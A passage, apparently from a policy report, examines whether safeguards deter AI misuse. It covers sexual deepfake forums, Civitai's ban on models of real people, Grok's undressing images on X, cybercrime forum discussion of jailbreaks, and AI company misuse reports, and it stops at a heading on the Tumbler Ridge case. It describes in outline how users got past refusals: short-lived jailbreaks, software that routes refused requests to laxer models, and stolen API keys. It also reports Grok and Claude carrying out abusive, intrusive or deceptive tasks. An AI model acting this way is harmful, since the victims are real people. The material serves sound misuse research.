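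Explaining a refusal creates problems for an AI chatbot that a search engine hardly faces. If the chatbot reveals which part of a request triggered the refusal, a determined user learns what to reword. An accusing message can also upset people who meant no harm. Several of the people who contacted the helpline after seeing Pornhub's warning feared the police were coming for them, and some who replied to the warning chatbot angrily insisted that they had done nothing illegal. AI chatbots would probably provoke such reactions more often, because so many of the requests they refuse are innocent.

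An AI company could test this better than Google did. It could randomly vary the wording of its refusals and, because its users have accounts, track for weeks who asks again. It still could not see who took the same request to another company's chatbot.

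## Sexual deepfakes: a closed forum, banned models and a restricted chatbot

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or having sex, almost always without that person's consent. Making one used to take skill with editing software, but now it can take one photograph and a short instruction to an AI tool. In May 2025 the best-known deepfake forum closed, and a large library of AI models banned models made to depict real people. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot, Grok, which had been editing photos to undress women and posting the results publicly for anyone who asked.

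### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The forum, MrDeepfakes, opened a week after Reddit's February 2018 ban of r/deepfakes, where users put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that r/deepfakes had more than 90,000 subscribers, many of whom moved to the new site. Members could watch deepfakes there and get help with face-swapping software that was hard for beginners to use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the site allowed only celebrities as subjects and that custom work cost money. At its peak in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

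On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them. The forum MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The timing suggests a connection with the Act, but nobody has confirmed one.

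### Activity on three other sites

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened to deepfake activity elsewhere. The study treated the House vote and the closure as a single event and followed three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A, which the study leaves unnamed to avoid advertising it, is a large pornographic forum with a section for deepfakes of well-known people. Website B, also unnamed, is an image-sharing site where users label posts with categories such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the study covered the Adult Requests section, in which users ask others to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86% were requests for deepfakes.

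For each deepfake section, the researchers built a synthetic control from sections of the same site on other kinds of pornography. The table shows how much actual activity differed from the control in the 23 weeks after the vote. A contributor counts as newly active if they post after at least two months without posting.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
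| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The researchers calculated p-values by repeating the analysis on each comparison section as if it were the target, then ranking all the sections by how sharply they diverged from their controls. Deepfakes on Website A ranked first of 27, for a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. Adult Requests, the 4chan section, also ranked first, but of only ten sections, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.10. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper marks the result as significant.

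The clearest gaps are large compared with ordinary traffic. Over the whole study, Website A's deepfake section received roughly 1,500 posts a week and Adult Requests roughly 10,000, so the gaps equal about half an average week's traffic in the deepfake section and a third in Adult Requests. On Website B, the "AI-generated" gap is about a ninth of an average week's traffic. The results for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" are compatible with no change. The researchers dropped the contributor counts for both categories because no synthetic control matched them before the vote.

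Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly displaced deepfake activity rather than suppressing it. As a precedent, they cite a study of two American laws against sex trafficking, which found that advertising on offshore sites grew within months after two large sex-advertising sites closed in 2018. But the evidence that deepfake activity did not fall on these three sites is much stronger than the evidence that it moved there from MrDeepfakes.

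### Whether the growth came from MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was probably too small to account for most of the growth, even if all its contributors had moved to other sites. An earlier study, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use for comparison, counted 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos there and 48,734 such posts. That works out at fewer than 200 posts a week over the site's life, while Website A alone gained 737. Website A's extra contributors add up to about 2,560 in 23 weeks, more than the total counted on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough because the MrDeepfakes count predates the closure, and anyone who returns to Website A after two months away is counted as newly active again. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes could also have started posting elsewhere.

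The timing also doesn't fit a simple migration. Activity on Website A began to diverge from the control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and seven before the closure, when users could hardly have been looking for a replacement for a forum that was still open. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to 16 March, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, but the break became much sharper. The ratio of the mismatch after the event to the mismatch before it rose from 79 to 635 for posts, which means the control had tracked the section closely until March. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, under which sites had to assess their risks by 16 March.

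On 4chan the growth began after the vote, but an incident had taken the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, only three days before the vote. Traffic did not recover until about 19 May, so it is hard to tell whether the growth was a response to the vote or the closure, or simply reflected how users returned after the outage. Most of the requests in the sample were also for deepfakes that MrDeepfakes had not allowed, because they concerned private individuals, whom users described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

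Better AI tools could have produced the same pattern even if no one had moved between sites. The synthetic controls consist of ordinary pornography, which gains little from a new image generator, so they cannot account for a technical advance that makes deepfakes easier to produce. In February 2025, for example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan, an open-weight video model. Cui and colleagues attribute two thirds of the deepfake videos they found on 4chan a year later to Wan. This does not prove that Wan caused the rise on Website A, but its release fits the timing of the rise better than the closure of MrDeepfakes does.

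The results from Website B also point to AI tools. The "AI-generated" category grew, but it can include pictures of people who do not exist. "Fakes", the category for images altered to look like someone else, showed no clear change, and "Celebrities" declined gradually. The researchers acknowledge that users may have stopped applying labels that could attract attention. Alternatively, the site may have received more AI pornography of imaginary people.

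Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted activity by section and did not match accounts with those on MrDeepfakes, so their study is weaker evidence of displacement than the Nielsen data on Parler, which tracked the same people from one site to another. They also did not measure viewing, so the closure may have reduced the audience for deepfakes even if the number of new ones kept rising.

The study does not fully test the TAKE IT DOWN Act either. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites were removing deepfakes because of it. The Act would be hard to enforce on at least two of them. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. On 4chan, threads disappear within days, often before anyone could process a complaint.

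### Who makes the images on 4chan

Cui and colleagues returned to the Adult Requests section for 41 days between January and March 2026 and used software to sort its posts. They identified 24,105 deepfakes and 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for images of people who were not celebrities. Most requesters could not make the images themselves, so they posted an ordinary photograph of someone they knew and waited for one of the more skilled users, whom the forum calls "wizards", to reply with a deepfake.

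Only 22.6% of the requests received one, though the true figure is probably higher because the face-matching software would have missed some replies. The shortage of willing makers is a form of friction that nobody designed. It is a little surprising that so many people accept this friction, since some commercial "nudify" services charge as little as six cents an image. Requesters may not know about these services, may want video, or may be unwilling to leave payment details.

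Much of the supply comes from a few people. In the sample, 61 users posted under a fixed name and shared at least five deepfakes each. They made about a fifth of the deepfakes, and the ten most productive made about 13.5%. Requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened a new thread. Removing these users might reduce the abuse more than closing a section of the forum would. But 91% of posts were anonymous, so other prolific makers may have gone unnoticed, and 17 of the 61 were already teaching others to make deepfakes.

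### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Many of these makers use open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. To make such a generator depict a particular person reliably, users add a LoRA, a small file that is trained on photographs of that person and adjusts the generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes instructions for making one with about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. Anyone with the necessary software can instead download a LoRA that someone else has made.

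Until May 2025 the main place to find deepfake models was Civitai, a website where users share image models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not every download led to a sexual image, and one person may have downloaded many models. Of about 2,100 deepfake models they examined more closely on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Civitai already banned suggestive pictures of real people, but it allowed models that could produce them as long as the sample images were decent.

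A small group supplied a large share of the models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded at least one "Celebrity" model. About half of them had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined 4,847 "bounties" (paid requests for images or models) posted on Civitai before February 2025, and also found that a small number of users accounted for most of the deepfake activity.

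Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had started saving copies earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face.

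404 Media traced the same files from Civitai to Hugging Face, which is much more direct evidence of displacement than the growth of other forums after MrDeepfakes closed. The displacement seems limited, since the copies found on Hugging Face amount to only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. But other copies may have survived elsewhere, and the archivists may have saved the most popular models first.

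Because copies of the models moved to Hugging Face, removing them from Civitai only added friction. Anyone could search Civitai for a celebrity's name, but the copies on Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and users had to look them up on a separate archive website. A casual Civitai user might never hear of that website, but someone who asked on a deepfake forum would probably find it quickly.

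Hugging Face's rules also forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models that Transformer sent it in July 2025 but left others online, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 5,000 remain. Data from 4chan partly show what happens to deleted models in general. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 explicitly sexual models through links in Adult Requests, nearly all on one archive platform. Of the models shared through that platform, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download.

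That figure shows that determined users can still get many of the deleted models. It doesn't show what share of them survived, because the researchers counted only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had vanished completely. The ban's effect on the number of deepfakes is unknown, since nobody has compared downloads before and after it or measured how many images people made with the copies.

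Even complete removal would have protected mainly celebrities. Nearly all the LoRAs of specific people that Cui and colleagues found were of famous women, who have many photographs online. Newer tools can undress or animate a person from one photograph, so someone who wants a deepfake of a classmate does not need a LoRA of her. Civitai's ban could not restrict those tools, many of which are open-weight.

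### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. In late 2025, any X user could reply to somebody's photo and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Grok also has a separate app and website, whose image generator gained a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025.

Use of the feature surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and judged 65% to be sexualized. Its estimate of three million sexualized images, which The Decoder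 sets out in detail, includes images of men and about 23,000 of apparent children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so many were less explicit than the videos on MrDeepfakes. However, Grok often posted them where the victim and her followers would see them.

X restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January 2026 (the evening of 8 January in America), it added friction by limiting image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. To the extent that the block worked, this removed the capability from one venue.

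### What the paywall and the block achieved

Conger and colleagues say the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had made as many images as before and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%.

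The other figures come from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). A short news summary, The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, attributes to her a count of roughly 1,500 an hour after the paywall, which is also a fall of 78%. The agreement may be a coincidence, and the later count is second-hand and undated. If it is right, few people were willing to pay $8 a month to keep publicly generating sexualized images of strangers, at least in the first days.

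The paywall does not seem to have changed what the remaining users asked for. In Oh's later count, sexualized images made up about 60% of Grok's public output, close to the 65% the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found before, although the two used different methods. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* (2026) found that free users could still edit a picture through a menu on X and then post the result themselves.

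A subscription could also deter people by linking abuse to a payment card. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, conceded that the paywall might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make abusers easier to trace, but argued that tracing offers little comfort when so few cases end in conviction. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), doubted that payment details would identify abusers at all.

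AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in the last week of December to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came before or on the day of X's announcement, so the company had probably started blocking requests before announcing the block. If the total number of images also fell by 78%, Grok would have produced about 96% fewer images of people in minimal clothing. This estimate is rough because nobody published an hourly count after the block. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

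Other events in the same fortnight could have discouraged users. Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator opened an investigation. Users may also have grown bored with making the images. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from X's restrictions, although the sudden drop to almost no images from unpaid accounts is hard to explain any other way.

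### The separate app

Grok's own app and website stayed open throughout. In mid-January, WIRED reporters used free accounts on the website to remove clothing from pictures of two men, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test in which nine reporters asked the chatbot to alter pictures, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

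These tests show that someone who moved from X to the app could often get what they wanted, but not how many people did so. AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief gives no earlier figure, so this result cannot show whether the restrictions on X sent more people to the app. In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found explicit images and videos of celebrities among the public creations on Grok Imagine, the image generator. xAI removed the ones WIRED found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

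### People who came across a tool and people who looked for one

Many people who used Grok on X seem to have been casual users. They could use it by replying to a photograph, without having to find a forum, install software or get past any safeguard. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts. In WIRED's *Grok is pushing AI undressing mainstream*, an analyst who has tracked deepfakes for years said that users were "literally everyone, of all backgrounds" and posted from their main accounts with "zero concern".

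The scale of the surge also suggests that ease of use mattered more than a new technical ability. Nudifying websites had existed for years, but according to Nolan, the five leading deepfake sites averaged only 79 new images an hour when Grok was posting thousands. As with sports betting on phones, a small reduction in effort brought in many people who had not sought out the activity before. Musk's post also contributed by showing millions of people what Grok could do and making it look like a joke.

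Users of specialist forums were more persistent. WIRED's January article describes a pornography forum whose members had been making explicit videos with Grok's app. After xAI tightened the app's filters, some reported that their prompts still worked after "a few tries". Others were stuck, including a British user who said Grok was now blocking requests from all four of his accounts. Another blamed people on X for drawing attention to the tool. Friction can therefore frustrate even determined users, at least until they find another tool, though a handful of comments is too few to tell how many gave up. Ding and colleagues report that some people who use Grok for this purpose have formed groups on Telegram.

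Researchers did not measure the net effect in either case, so the evidence does not establish that restrictions work on casual users and fail on people who seek out a forum. On X, they measured activity on the platform that imposed the restriction, where a fall is most likely, but did not count what people did in the app. For MrDeepfakes, they measured activity at other venues, where only an increase could reveal displacement, but did not count what disappeared with the forum.

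There is still good reason to expect less displacement from X. A man who wanted to humiliate a woman under her own post could use Grok's app instead, but he would have to save her photograph, make the image in the app and post it himself. Someone who did it only because others were doing it might not bother. But for a person who wanted a sexual image to keep, the app was at least as good as Grok's account on X, since it was private and, according to AI Forensics, produced far more explicit pictures.

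## Chatbot safeguards as seen from cybercrime forums

Criminals discuss chatbots on hacking and fraud forums, much as makers of deepfakes discussed Grok after xAI tightened its restrictions. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read thousands of these forum discussions to learn how members use AI and what gets in their way. Their study provides the most direct evidence of how would-be misusers respond to a chatbot's safeguards. Because it relies on what forum members told one another, it is better evidence of how they experienced the restrictions than of how much crime the restrictions prevented.

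### How the researchers chose the threads

The threads come from CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from forums and chat channels. Anyone can join these forums, which cover hacking, romance scams, cheating at video games and ways of making easy money online. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept a whole thread if a single post matched. The resulting 97,895 threads were started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025, and many of them barely concern AI.

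Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from groups that software had sorted by topic. The remaining 2,603 were all the threads that a small language model had marked as being about coding or hacking with AI, although about a fifth were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that this automated selection would have been misleading on its own, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random threads.

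The researchers had also used the language model to pick out threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but its labels were almost always wrong, so the study has no count of the novices who succeeded or failed. Its finding that few novices benefited relies on the researchers' own reading.

### Novices and chatbots sold as criminal

Until late 2024, developers advertised "dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT on most of the major forums. These chatbots supposedly had no safeguards and had often received extra training on hacking material. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of crime and posted chats that covered forbidden subjects, mostly in general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that a novice had learned to hack from one or used one to build a working tool. Many reviewers said the chatbots were not very useful, and some said they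 could not produce usable code without a lot of expert guidance.

The people behind one widely reported criminal chatbot eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. Other products also relied on existing models. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues cite, traced 212 such services to only eight underlying ones. TechAfrica News (2026) reports Google's finding that Xanthorox, advertised as having its own AI, relied on commercial models. Sellers who depend on a commercial model can lose their product if its provider closes their accounts, as Google says it did.

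As interest in criminal chatbots faded, members turned to jailbreaking ordinary ones. This worked at first, but from late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many thought the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American rivals. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models run on their own computers. These jailbreaks keep working because no company can update the model, but the models were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave much worse answers.

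Novices could also use the ready-made attack scripts that are common on the forums. Sellers often give these scripts away once they become less effective. Someone who knows little about programming can run one more easily than they can correct faulty code from a chatbot. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot was a poor substitute for that company.

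### Skilled users and fraudsters

Members who could already program found chatbots more useful. Like programmers elsewhere, they used chatbots to look up syntax, explain error messages and write routine code. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts to retrieve email from a server before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of the success stories came from members' day jobs or legal hobby projects. There is little reason for safeguards to block such requests, but the same help is useful for the ordinary parts of a criminal project.

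The gains were modest. Users said they needed to understand code well enough to notice the chatbot's mistakes, and checking its work took up some of the time they saved. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

AI made a larger difference to low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. Members used it to fill websites with text to attract advertising money, produce e-books, and run fake profiles in romance scams. Here too, most of the requests would be harmless in another setting. Some members reported that their profits fell as everyone automated the same schemes, so competition limited the schemes even though safeguards did not.

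Safeguards seem to have mattered more for images. In 2023 one forum member offered to make any woman appear nude for $1 a picture. Hughes and colleagues infer that such sellers had customers because mainstream tools made these images hard to produce, and they suggest tracking prices to measure how well safeguards work. By that measure, the six-cent "nudify" services suggest that the friction has largely disappeared, but better open-weight generators and cheaper computing would also lower the price, even if companies' safeguards had not weakened.

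### The trade in accounts

The forums also have an active trade in chatbot accounts and in help for people whom providers have banned. Many buyers want a cheaper subscription because they keep reaching their usage limits. A resold account does not remove a model's refusals, since the buyer gets the same model with the same filters. It mainly helps people get around a ban, a block on their country or a high price.

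Sellers also offer API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Sophos, a security company, found brokers advertising keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Both sellers Sophos describes were new to the market but quickly attracted interest.

Buyers risk being cheated, and in 2026 forum members increasingly complained about fake offers of Claude access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Such frauds give buyers a reason to distrust resellers, just as police decoy sites gave customers a reason to distrust booters.

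### The first half of 2026

Coding tools improved sharply around the end of 2025, so Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026. The enlarged collection has 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of these are from the seven added months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. Hughes and colleagues do not explain the increase, which may reflect changes in what they collected as well as growing interest in AI.

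The researchers report that forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at the same time as legitimate programmers. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others finished a program with AI but found that nobody would pay for it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working fairly well. However, in spring 2026 one member shared a jailbreak that they said worked for most requests.

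The study's conclusion about novices still holds for these forums, though the newer evidence is thinner. The researchers read 575 threads from the enlarged collection, 548 of them selected by the kind of automated method they had called misleading on its own. Because these threads were chosen for discussing AI coding, they probably exaggerate how common it has become. They should also be more likely to include novices boasting of success, so the novices' continued complaints are informative. The earlier finding that adoption was patchy has held up less well, because by mid-2026 AI had become a normal way to write code on many of the forums.

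### Whether safeguards explain the novices' failure

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are "useful and effective" at adding friction to large-scale use by novices, but say that safeguards cannot stop motivated attackers. The first conclusion is surprising because the researchers are otherwise critical of the AI industry, and so less likely to have been looking for a reason to praise it.

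The complaints about short-lived jailbreaks are good evidence that safeguards added friction, but much weaker evidence that the friction prevented crime. Novices did not become capable hackers by using criminal chatbots with few or no safeguards, nor did they before late 2024, when jailbreaks were easier to find. In 2026 beginners struggled even with ordinary coding, which requires no jailbreak. This suggests that lack of skill held novices back more than lack of access did, and some may have had little interest in doing more than talk.

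These observations do not show that safeguards are unnecessary, however. The criminal chatbots and the mainstream ones that people jailbroke in 2023 often ran on weak models. A better model requires less skill from its user, so a refusal might now deny a novice help that would have been useless to them three years ago. The forum data can't show whether this is so, because they include no novices with unrestricted access to a leading model.

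The researchers argue that even a safeguard people can get past may prevent them from building a business, because a service that relies on a jailbreak fails when the jailbreak stops working. This argument about scale does not depend on novices' skill. Collier and Thomas had made a similar argument about repeated police action against booters.

This argument works only when the provider can recognise the misuse. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled, because nothing in a single conversation revealed the deception. The studio could operate at this scale with a mainstream model and didn't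 need a service sold as criminal.

### Successful criminals outside the sample

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people who profit from AI may have good reason to keep quiet about it, but argue that real successes would have led to a visible trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier innovations did. They found little such trade. They also note that studying open forums misses invitation-only groups and more serious criminals, and that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. The study did not set out to cover states or organised gangs.

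Reports from AI companies cover some of these missing people. The first three cases in this table come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), and the last two come from its September 2026 report.

| Case | Who was responsible | What Claude did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data and drafted ransom notes | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month, with demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 |
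| Ransomware sales, 2025 | A seller in Britain with little apparent skill | Wrote most of the difficult code | Packages on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Fraudulent remote work, 2025 | North Koreans with little apparent skill | Prepared them for interviews and did much of their programming | Jobs at Western technology companies, with wages going to the regime |
| Hacktivism, spring 2026 | One French speaker | Helped exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
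| Data theft, 2026 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Carried out much of the work inside victims' networks | Data from about 200 customers of a single software company, among other thefts |

The extortion campaign is the clearest evidence that safeguards can fail against a determined user. Its victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity only after the attacks. The criminal was probably already skilled, since they gave Claude a set of preferred attack techniques. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The Verge that one sophisticated person could now do what had taken a team, according to remarks reproduced by OODA Loop. The case therefore fits the finding that AI mainly helps skilled people, though "saving time" understates how much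 Claude helped here.

The ransomware seller challenges the forum study more directly. The seller advertised on criminal forums from January 2025, well within the period the study covered, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the code for avoiding security software without Claude. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware on sale that incorporated AI, and only trivial products whose sellers said AI had helped write them. But a seller doesn't have to mention that AI wrote the code, and a search for AI terms could miss an advertisement that leaves this out.

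Anthropic reports no sales or victims, so the ransomware may have done little damage. The company also judged the seller's ability from their requests to Claude, and a competent programmer may delegate work they could do themselves. Still, the case shows that at least one apparently unskilled person got much further than the novices on the forums.

The study's claim that coding help mostly benefits skilled people does not fit the North Korean workers, who, according to Anthropic, could not write basic code or professional emails without Claude yet kept their jobs. Refusals could have done little to stop them, because 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. Anthropic had to identify the people behind the accounts, which it did with help from public reporting and information from other organisations.

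### How common such cases are

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are not typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Anthropic gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give and the possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

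The researchers found more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live attacks in the second half. Skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that only skilled people benefit, although Claude itself graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools.

These accounts are a selected group too. Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. More importantly, someone who gave up after a refusal would probably not appear in the data. The forum study includes many people who failed and complained, while Anthropic's sample consists of people who persisted long enough to be banned. Neither source can show what share of would-be misusers the safeguards stopped.

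Other companies also disagree about how much AI has changed cybercrime. OpenAI (2025) largely agrees with the forum study, reporting that misusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster but do not gain new ways to attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one case in which the company banned accounts it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups developing malware. According to IT Brew (2025), ChatGPT refused their clearly malicious requests.

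Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), by contrast, reports that attackers have gone beyond using AI to work faster and begun to use new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. It also says that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made crime easier for less sophisticated people. The security company Rapid7 likewise argues that AI "lowers friction" and widens the range of people able to commit crimes. Market growth shows demand for such tools, but Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that the buyers had succeeded and found few. They also caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat.

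Attacks by well-resourced groups are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two computing students, that used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The forum study found nothing similar, but it covered only members of open forums, so it should not reassure anyone about states.

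### What blocked users did next

Account bans sometimes keep determined users off a provider's service without stopping their attacks. In October 2024 a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of them before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. According to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites, the group went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims. Its attacks might have been worse with Claude's help.

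Stolen access makes bans less effective. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely with API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To end this access, someone has to notice the theft and cancel the key, which interrupts an innocent customer's service.

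Other users combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may choose different models for different stages of their work. Anthropic found an example in a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some were virologists doing work that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. These users were professional scientists, not forum novices, but the case shows that software can redirect a request one model would refuse to another model without any effort from the user.

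Stronger safeguards on one model can also push users to another model from the same company. Anthropic says that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities to train their own model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

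## A banned ChatGPT user who came back: the Tumbler Ridge case

Most of the banned users Anthropic describes were running fraud or hacking operations. Account bans became a political issue in Canada because of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025, and she opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself.

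### From the flag to the second account

OpenAI's software flagged the first account for conversations about gun violence, and staff then read them. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

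It is disputed how close that decision was. People suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The British Columbia government alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected such a recommendation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested either claim.

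OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who open a new account after a ban for violence, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

### What is known about the chatbot's role

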